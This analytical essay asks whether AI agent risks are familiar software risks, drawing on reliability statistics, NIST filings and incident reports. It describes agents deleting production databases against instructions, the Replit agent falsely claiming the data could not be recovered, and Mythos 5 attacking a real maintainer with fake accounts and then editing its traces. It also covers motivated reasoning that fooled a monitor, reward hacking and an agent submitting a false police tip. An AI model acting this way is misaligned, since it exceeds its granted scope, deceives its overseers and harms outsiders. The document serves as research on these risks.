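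The comparison of rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the scores work. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so even poor agents start with fairly high reliability scores and have less room to improve. The least accurate agent on the dashboard had an outcome consistency of 0.80, well above most of the others. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds half the time has become more useful but less consistent. The scores themselves are better evidence, since even the best agents, which get about four tasks in five right, often succeed on one run and fail on the next.

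The study also doesn't show how much each source of variation contributes. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, so those agents kept their random sampling. GAIA uses the live web, which can change between runs. The simulated customer in τ-bench may not say the same thing each time. Rabanser and colleagues add that they tested only one scaffolding per benchmark, and that products running at a higher temperature may be less reliable than their results suggest.

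Many companies want an agent to pass difficult cases to a person, but the agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0 percent, scored 0.54 for telling its successes from its failures, barely better than guessing. Agents have become better at estimating how often they are right overall, but that doesn't help anyone decide which cases to check. Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, so a security team that flags unusual sequences of actions to find intruders will get false alarms from an agent doing its ordinary work.

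Scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when a model rewrote its instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. These scores probably understate the effect because they compare total accuracy before and after, which lets new failures and new successes cancel out. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that agents coped better with broken tools than with casual English. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where only a few actions are possible, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different search.

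### Repeated runs and failure-free tests

A single success rate doesn't show how much trouble variation causes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of independent runs. Its chance of succeeding on all five runs of a task is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, while its chance of succeeding on at least one is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999 percent. Researchers publish both kinds of figure, as pass^k (all *k* attempts succeed) and pass@k (at least one does). The higher figure is relevant to a programmer who asks for five versions of some code and keeps the best. An airline issuing refunds needs the lower one, because it can't choose the best of several attempts. To succeed on all five runs 90 percent of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 98 percent on each.

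The independence assumption makes a large difference. An agent that also succeeds on 90 percent of runs, but always on the same nine tasks out of ten, would succeed five times in a row on 90 percent of tasks. It would also be much easier to manage, because the company could find out which tasks it fails and give them to somebody else. Real agents fall between these two cases, as the outcome scores show.

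The same multiplication applies to a job with several steps. Kahn describes a study of three medical AI tools used one after another, with accuracies of 90, 85 and 97 percent and a combined reliability of 74 percent. The combined figure is the product of the three accuracies, so it holds only if the tools' mistakes are independent and no later tool corrects an earlier one.

Testing can't easily rule out rare failures either. Suppose a company runs an agent 300 times without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs aren't enough to show that. At 10,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 1 percent would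 mean 100 failures daily.

Princeton University told NIST that agents working alone in critical settings will probably need a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 percent. By the same calculation, a company would need about 3,000 clean runs to establish the lower rate and about 300,000 for the higher one. It would have to start again whenever the provider updated the model. The runs would also have to be a random sample of the requests the agent will actually receive, not repetitions of one request.

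Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan mention that if past progress continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in failures will be about as hard as the one before. Their experiments don't test that prediction.

### The comparison with safety engineering

A defender of the reduction argument can reply that ordinary computing has never been fully repeatable. In a distributed system, where many computers work together over a network, messages arrive in a different order each time. If two cash machines read the same account balance at the same moment, together they may pay out more than the customer has. This kind of error, called a concurrency bug, may appear once in a million transactions and never during testing. Disks and memory chips also fail without warning. Engineers run banks and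 aircraft on such systems by estimating how often each part fails, adding spares, retrying failed operations and keeping the chance of a disaster below a target. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers could treat an agent with a measured failure rate like any other unreliable part.

Much of this does transfer to agents. Rabanser and colleagues took their four groups of measures from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and Princeton University recommended that companies set minimum scores before using an agent outside a trial. The approach works well for a narrow job that an agent repeats many times, such as sorting invoices into five categories. A company can test the agent on a large random sample of real invoices, measure how often it is wrong, and decide whether that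 error rate is acceptable.

The traditional way of measuring reliability works less well when an agent may receive any request. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate this, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is well defined for agents. If an agent changes the right booking but skips the identity check, the result could count as a success or a failure, depending on the definition. Nobody can list all the requests users will make, and the websites and tools an agent depends on keep changing.

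A disk's failure rate is useful because disks do much the same work from one year to the next, but an agent's failure rate is an average over whatever requests the testers chose. Suppose 2 percent of real requests are unusual, and the agent fails on half of those but handles all the others correctly. A test of only ordinary requests will find no failures, however long it runs, even though the agent will fail on 1 percent of real requests.

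Retries and spares also depend on conditions that agents often don't meet. A retry requires a sign that something failed. A program whose network connection drops gets an error message and can try again, but an agent that refunds the wrong amount gets a confirmation. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to which refunds were wrong, so the company needs another way to detect them. Sp 
ares protect a system when they fail independently, but copies of one model may fail together.

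Roads are open-ended too, and carmakers have a standard, ISO/PAS 21448, for hazards that arise when every component works as intended but the car still does something dangerous. Researchers at Princeton University consider these hazards directly analogous to the failures of agents. Carmakers handle them partly by restricting where and when an automated system may drive, and a company can restrict an agent's job in the same way. Most leading models coped well with rewording on τ-bench's narrow set of tasks, which suggests that this would help. But a company that restricts an agent to a few kinds of request loses much of what it wanted from a general assistant.

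Severity causes a separate difficulty, because no fixed scale can represent a worst case that nobody has worked out. Safety engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a failure by the harm it would do, which requires some idea of the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed on 80 percent of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. The researchers' own severity score gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and the most serious kind a weight of 1, so even the loss of a company's whole database would count as only four times as bad as a small mistake. They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because they know that averages hide disasters.

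A company can set a worst case by limiting what the agent can do. If an agent can refund at most £50 per request, 100 wrong refunds a day cost at most £5,000. Multiplying probability by harm is then useful again, even though the agent is no more predictable. An agent with access to email, files and a shell has no such limit, because the harm depends on which message it sends or which file it deletes.

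### Why a passed test covers so little

Random variation in an agent's behaviour is a familiar risk. Engineers know where it comes from and can remove most of it if they accept slower responses, and they can measure whatever they leave in. Silent updates are a familiar risk at larger scale. Engineers can still, in principle, pin a version and test the next one, but thorough testing may take thousands of runs each time.

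Sensitivity to the content of a request is different because it undermines an assumption behind ordinary software testing, that a few well-chosen tests can cover a vast number of inputs. A tester who has checked that an accounting program adds the right tax to an invoice for £180 doesn't need to try £181, since the same lines of code handle both. If the tax rate changes at £1,000, the tester can see that in the code and try an amount on either side.

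A model has no lines of code that show which requests it will treat alike. A tester can try 50 ways of asking for a refund and get the right result each time, but can't establish that the model will treat a fifty-first the same way. More tests make a failure less likely on the kinds of requests the tester thought of, but give little information about others. This is a new risk for agents with open-ended jobs, because developers can't assume that past tests predict later behaviour in normal use, even with a pinned model and no randomness. A developer who corrects one failure also can't point to a changed line of code to show which other requests the correction affects.

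## Harm by an agent that stays within its permissions

An agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked or tampered with it. It may be following a request, using only access that its owner gave it, and working as its developer intended. Such cases are hard to fit into the reduction argument, which traces every agent harm to a flaw, malice, tampering or excess access. Anthropic (2026) described three in its 9 March comments to NIST, as illustrations rather than reports of real incidents.

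### Three examples from Anthropic

In the first example, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. If the mailbox has 400 emails from the last month and 150 from that person, with 20 in both groups, the agent deletes 530 emails instead of the 20 the user intended. Anthropic treats this as the agent finding a path the user never meant to authorise, but the agent's reading of the instruction is the more natural one. A careful human assistant might have read it the same way, but asked before deleting so much.

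The second agent has no access to email, but finds that it can send a message by writing it in the description of a one-to-one calendar invitation. Whether that is a problem depends on why the agent has no email access. If the administrator wanted to stop it contacting people, they overlooked that calendar invitations can carry messages. If they just saw no need for email, they might be glad that the agent told a colleague about a change of room. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference between resourceful and unwanted behaviour often depends on context the agent cannot see.

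The third agent has no access to the personnel system, but works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage. If a team of four has a salary budget of £310,000, and offer letters show that three members earn £70,000, £75,000 and £80,000, the fourth must earn £85,000, even though no document contains that figure. Database specialists have long called this the inference problem. Someone permitted to read each record separately can combine them to learn a fact they are not permitted to see. An employee would have to want the figure and spend an afternoon finding the papers, but an agent might produce it in seconds while answering a general question about the budget.

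Anthropic says none of the three involves a conventional bug, a user's error or an attacker. A defender of the reduction argument could answer that the user should have worded the request better, that the calendar tool should not have accepted free text, and that offer letters don't belong in shared storage. These faults are easy to see afterwards, but the access looked reasonable until the agent used it in an unexpected way. If every permission that leads to harm counts as excessive, premise 4 is true by definition, but it no longer helps anyone decide what to restrict.

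### The federal definition of an incident

Anthropic also argues that US security guidance has no category for this kind of harm. It says the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident centres on events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". An agent whose user gave it access to a calendar arguably has authority to edit it. The harm may also come from an action, such as sending a message, while all the data stays intact and private.

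The definition in federal law is broader than this. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, an event is an incident if it meets either of two tests:

1. It actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system.
2. It violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

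Anthropic discusses only the first test. The second doesn't require damage to information or a lack of authority, so an agent with valid access can cause an incident by breaking a policy. The Department of Homeland Security's procurement rules include both tests in *3004.470-2 Definitions*.

The first test also covers more than Anthropic suggests. In the U.S. Code, integrity includes protection against improper destruction of information, and deleting 530 emails destroyed information. The remaining question is whether the agent had lawful authority to delete them. The section doesn't define lawful authority, and permission to use a mailbox is not obviously authority for every deletion the software allows, just as a cleaner's key to an office is not authority to shred the files there. Confidentiality includes authorised restrictions on disclosure and the protection of personal privacy, which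 could cover a salary the company had decided to keep private, even if the agent worked it out from documents it was allowed to read.

The calendar message is the hardest case to fit, because it need not destroy or reveal anything. It would meet the second test if a policy told users to keep the agent from contacting people. But an agent that finds a path nobody thought of is unlikely to break a rule, because somebody would have had to write one about that path. The gap Anthropic describes is therefore real but smaller than the company claims, since the law can cover an authorised agent that breaks a rule, though it covers much less where no rule existed.

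Anthropic has a stronger case against NIST's practical guidance. NIST's current guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to Anthropic, all seven of the guide's example incidents begin with "an attacker", and its detection advice concentrates on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent deleting emails with its own valid credentials might show none of these signs. Anthropic found similar gaps in other NIST publications. A guide to attacks on machine learning excludes failures caused by design flaws, and one on misuse excludes accidents. NIST's April 2024 draft on the risks of generative AI listed wrongly specified goals, but the final version in July left them out.

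Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft also asked NIST for updated incident definitions for these reasons. Both companies sell agents, but a wider definition would give their customers more incidents to report, so commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the request.

The federal agencies' new term "control incident" meets part of that request. The calendar case might count as one if the message left the company. The deleted emails probably would not count, since the user told the agent to delete emails.

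### The Replit deletion

Replit runs a service where people build apps by describing them to a coding agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he told the agent not to change any code without permission and declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a program. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" and had deleted the production database, the live one that the app used.

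Dhaka Stream reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to hide the loss. Its remark about panic is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason is true.

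Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and wrote, "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The agent had told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. But Masad said Replit had backups and a one-click restore, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that the company recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

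If agent risks are familiar software risks, the problem here was a badly set up system. The agent was developing an app with direct access to the live database, which experienced engineers avoid giving even to human developers. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and making rollback safer. If the agent had been able to reach only a test copy, Lemkin would not have lost live data. On this view, the lack of a familiar safeguard explains the loss, and preventing one of that size doesn't require a new kind.

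The argument that this incident shows a new risk concerns how the freeze was imposed. A software company can enforce a freeze through the system that stores its code, which then rejects changes until somebody lifts the restriction. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had the access to ignore it. By his own account, the agent had ignored earlier freezes, so he had some warning that an instruction was not enough to stop it. Agents obey most requests typed in English, which makes it easy to treat an instruction as if it were a permission setting. People have less reason to make that mistake with ordinary software, because nobody expects it to obey such requests.

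The agent's false statement about recovery also doesn't fit well with the view that agent risks are familiar software risks. Backups help only if the owner knows they exist, and Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. He was relying on the system that had caused the damage to assess it.

### The PocketOS deletion

Nine months later, another agent deleted another live database, and both the owner and the hosting company published detailed accounts. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the owner's side. Crane founded PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

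1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions.
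4. It sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database along with the backups on the same volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup that PocketOS could recover at first was three months old, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data.

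Railway's account supports the view that this was a familiar software risk. The token had the broadest access Railway offers, though narrower kinds existed, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway had not made the choice clear. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to direct commands. Crane says instead that customers could not restrict tokens at all, but he also directs most of his criticism at Railway's design.

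The argument that this risk is new again starts from written rules. Crane had told the agent never to guess, and when he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" that the user had not requested. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so that rule did not strictly cover the deletion. A written rule can therefore fail because the agent doesn't follow it or because its author didn't think of the action. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

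The PocketOS case is a less clear example than Replit of an agent acting within its permissions. Railway's system accepted the token for deletions, but nobody had given the agent that token for this job. The agent went looking for a token only after it ran into an obstacle.

### What an ordinary script would have done

Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system handled the agent's command exactly as it would have handled one from a script. A script that sent the same command would have destroyed the same data, but a script for routine work in staging would have contained that command only if somebody had put it there. It would normally have printed an error and stopped when it found mismatched credentials. In Lemkin's case, a script with no information about the freeze would still have left the database alone unless its author had included a command to delete one.

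*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes an accident in February 2026 that involved both an agent and an ordinary tool. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes online infrastructure according to a stored record of what it manages. He had left the record on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. He told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates and gave it the old record for comparison. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, then said it would have Terraform remove everything, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let it continue. Terraform worked as designed and deleted everything in the old record, including a course platform with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon restored the database a day later.

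Terraform would have done the same if an engineer had typed the command. Grigorev blames himself, and says Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Like the other deletions, this one involved a conventional weakness that somebody could have corrected.

The comparison with a script leaves out how the harmful command came to exist. A reviewer can search a script for commands that delete things, and a permission the script never uses does no harm unless an attacker takes over. Organisations have therefore got away with giving scripts much more access than they need. Crane's token could have stayed in its file for years without causing trouble. An agent may use any permission it can find, so excess access that used to be dangerous mainly when an intruder got in becomes dangerous in normal operation.

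Amazon rejects this kind of distinction. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that a badly configured role was the cause, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but in this case the agent made it. Amazon's statement shows that its access controls would have allowed a person to cause the disruption, but not that a person was equally likely to do so. Amazon also has a product to defend.

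The people in charge often accept or receive the blame in these cases. When an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. This assigns responsibility fairly, since a person decided what the agent could reach, but it doesn't explain why the agent deleted anything.

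### Wrong specifications

Ordinary programs also do harm when they work exactly as specified. If a company gives its payroll programmer the wrong tax threshold, the program will pay people the wrong amount. The carmakers' standard for hazards in systems that work as intended covers a related problem. Anthropic therefore exaggerates when it writes that for traditional software this category "barely existed". The deleted emails are a closely similar case, because the user's request was the specification and did not express what the user wanted.

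People can usually find and correct a wrong specification in ordinary software. If a payroll program makes the same mistake every month, staff complain, somebody traces the problem to one number, and changing that number corrects every later payslip. An agent's user supplies only a sentence or two, and the agent fills in the rest from its training and whatever it has read. Rewording a request to delete emails more clearly will help the next time the user wants emails deleted, but not when the user asks the same agent to reorganise a calendar.

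The comparison explains even less about the Replit incident. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing without permission was clear and correct. The agent did not follow it, and there was no faulty line of code for a developer to repair, as there would be in a conventional program.

### Employees with legitimate access

Employees can misuse legitimate access, and organisations already manage this risk. Wallsten and Lam report that the telecoms company Ericsson described agents to NIST as "new insiders". This comparison addresses much of Anthropic's point about authority. A hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical records has a valid login, but the hospital can still treat the lookup as an incident because it broke a policy. Many controls on employees, such as second approvals and records that the employee can't alter, work even when nobody knows the employee's motive.

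Other controls depend on the insider being human. A malicious employee knows that the employer would object and may fear dismissal, and investigators can look for a grievance or a debt. None of this applies to the agents in these cases, which were trying to complete their users' tasks. They are more like careless new employees. Employers manage carelessness by training people and giving them more access as they prove reliable, which works because someone who has been careful for a year will probably be careful next week. An agent's record is weaker evidence of how it will behave when its next task differs from the last.

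Employers also rely on employees' common sense to fill the gaps in their instructions. Few would think to tell a new engineer not to fix a login problem by deleting the customer database. Abdelwahab writes that people know the difference between staging and production, and that they stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going. This is too generous to engineers, who also delete live databases by accident, and Railway has an interest in drawing attention to the agent. But an engineer who found the wrong credentials in a test system would have had many chances to notice that deleting a volume was a strange way to fix them.

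Anthropic tries to train this kind of judgement into its models. Its March filing said an agent might pause and consult the user before an action such as dropping a production database. About six weeks later, one of its models deleted the PocketOS database without pausing. Anthropic had warned that no such mechanism was fully reliable, partly because a model often lacks information about how much depends on a particular system.

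Data loss in these cases is a familiar risk, since a separate backup can restore a database no matter who or what deleted it. An agent choosing a harmful action that its permissions allow is closer to a new risk, though the real incidents are weaker evidence for this than Anthropic's imagined ones. Investigators at Replit and Railway found ordinary defects, as incident responders assume they will. Fixing those defects protects customers from the same deletion, but it doesn't stop an agent from making a similarly bad choice with some other permission.

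## Agents that work around restrictions

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database searched for an access token after it ran into an obstacle. An agent that keeps looking for ways to reach its goal after one fails, or after someone refuses to allow it, may be said to show goal-directed persistence. This is a problem for permissions and sandboxes, which rely on the agent stopping when it is refused.

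### What an agent does with a refusal

When an ordinary program gets an error, it does whatever its programmer wrote for that case. It may print a message and stop, or repeat the request three times in case the fault was temporary. Anyone with the code can list the program's possible responses to a refusal, and there are usually only a few.

When an agent's action is refused, its scaffolding adds the error message to the model's input and calls the model again, so the model can use the refusal to choose the next step. Suppose a householder asks an agent to collect last year's invoices from the plumber's website, and the site rejects the password. The agent might search the mailbox for copies the plumber sent, as the householder would want. It might also log in with a password that the householder's husband saved on the same computer, which neither of them agreed to.

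People use agents partly because agents get past obstacles. An error message often doesn't show whether something is broken or forbidden, since an expired password and a deliberate ban can produce the same one. An employee would often know which it was, or could ask.

A program that keeps trying different routes is more likely to get past imperfect barriers than one that tries a single route. As a rough calculation, suppose an administrator has tried to close 50 routes to a database, each with 99 percent reliability, and the failures are independent. A program that tries one route gets through 1 percent of the time. A program that tries all 50 gets through if at least one is open, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, the administrator would have to close each route with about 99.98 percent reliability.

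These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that routes fail independently. A single rule that disconnects a machine from the network closes many routes at once, and if that rule fails, they all open. An open route does no harm until something finds it. A program that stops at the first refusal never tests the other 49 routes, so organisations have been able to tolerate many that are poorly closed.

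### The AISI test of July 2026

One of the best-documented cases comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models on two such networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

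Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had no part in the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve the change, and after someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several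 cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

None of the agents escaped from their sandbox or tried to. Mythos 5 worked around some technical limits, but the main limit it exceeded was the scope of its task. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

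AISI names persistence and the difficulty of the task as causes. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. This was an ordinary mistake by the people who set up the test, so it gives some support to the argument that agent risks reduce to familiar software risks. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because in some runs the agent worked around restrictions even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

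### Telling the model that the target was real

During the July run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". Cybersecurity exercises often contain simulated people, so the model might have mistaken real people for simulated ones, an error that better information would have corrected. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident.

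On long tasks, the scaffolding periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers used this feature to change what the model knew:

1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the internet was real.
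3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued or prepared the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section telling the model not to attack, it still did one or the other in 3 of 25 runs.

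Facts about the target made no difference to the attack rate, while a plain prohibition prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs. An instruction therefore helps a lot, but it can't replace a permission setting. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. A prohibition might also work better in the user's own instructions than in a summary the agent reads when it already has a plan under way.

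Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All the models also started from a half-finished attack, and they may have been more likely to continue one than to begin one.

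When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project as evidence of a simulation in 90 percent of its answers. The file contained instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, but human programmers who use that agent have the same file. Another argument was that the exercise must be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

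The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. The one-sidedness is somewhat weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook. But Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

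This kind of reasoning also weakens monitoring. Anthropic uses a monitor to check records of its models' work for misbehaviour. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that the monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### How training could produce persistence

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model attempts a coding task ten times and runs into a locked folder each time. In seven attempts it stops and reports the problem, and in three it gets the contents another way and finishes the code. If the grader checks only whether the code works, those three attempts get full marks and the other seven get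 zero. Training then unintentionally makes the model slightly more likely to look for a way around a locked folder.

A grader could also reward stopping, but it would have to identify when stopping was right. That depends on whether the lock was a fault or a prohibition, and the grader may be no better than the model at distinguishing the two.

Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training favoured models that reach conclusions useful for finishing a task, whether or not the evidence supports them. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lack detailed information about the training. The replays show that the reasoning was biased in one direction, but not how the bias arose.

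An experiment by Anthropic is evidence that training on tasks can have broader unwanted side effects. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper about an experimental model trained in coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. Anthropic attributes this to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The experiment supports the general idea that a habit from training can spread to other situations, but Mythos 5 is a different model and may have developed its persistence some other way.

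### Results for other models

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues had an automated system generate 100 fictional cybersecurity challenges. Each had a stated target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model then attacked an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. A simulator again supplied all the results of the model's actions, and the developers' filters were off.

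| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
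| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models did much better after Mythos 5. OpenAI's got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is about this increase in attacks. The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring, because the model mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult and might attack more often where attacking was easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

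Some models also noticed that the situation was artificial. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often when it has reason to think the target is real. The later Anthropic models might instead attack more often when they don't suspect a test, because they often suspected one here, and models with that suspicion generally did not attack. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2 percent of runs.

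Anthropic's models could therefore have improved because of better training or because they got better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which. The difference matters to a company that relies on a test before using an agent. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. This would normally suggest a rate below about 1 percent in similar scenarios, but the estimate applies outside tests only if the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect one.

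### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

The AISI test gave agents a very hard task and the means to attack people. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of milder conduct, some of it during the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides the cases into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
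- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- getting past limits on the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but this also makes its account hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

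The best-known case is closer to harm within permissions than to working around a restriction. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the agent filled in a form, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. The form is open to the public, so the agent had not been refused access.

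The delay in finding the tip is relevant to both kinds of harm. A form completed by an agent looks much like any other completed form. On 7 October, 81 days after the agent submitted the tip, Anthropic told the police about it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip and complained that they had waited months to hear. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

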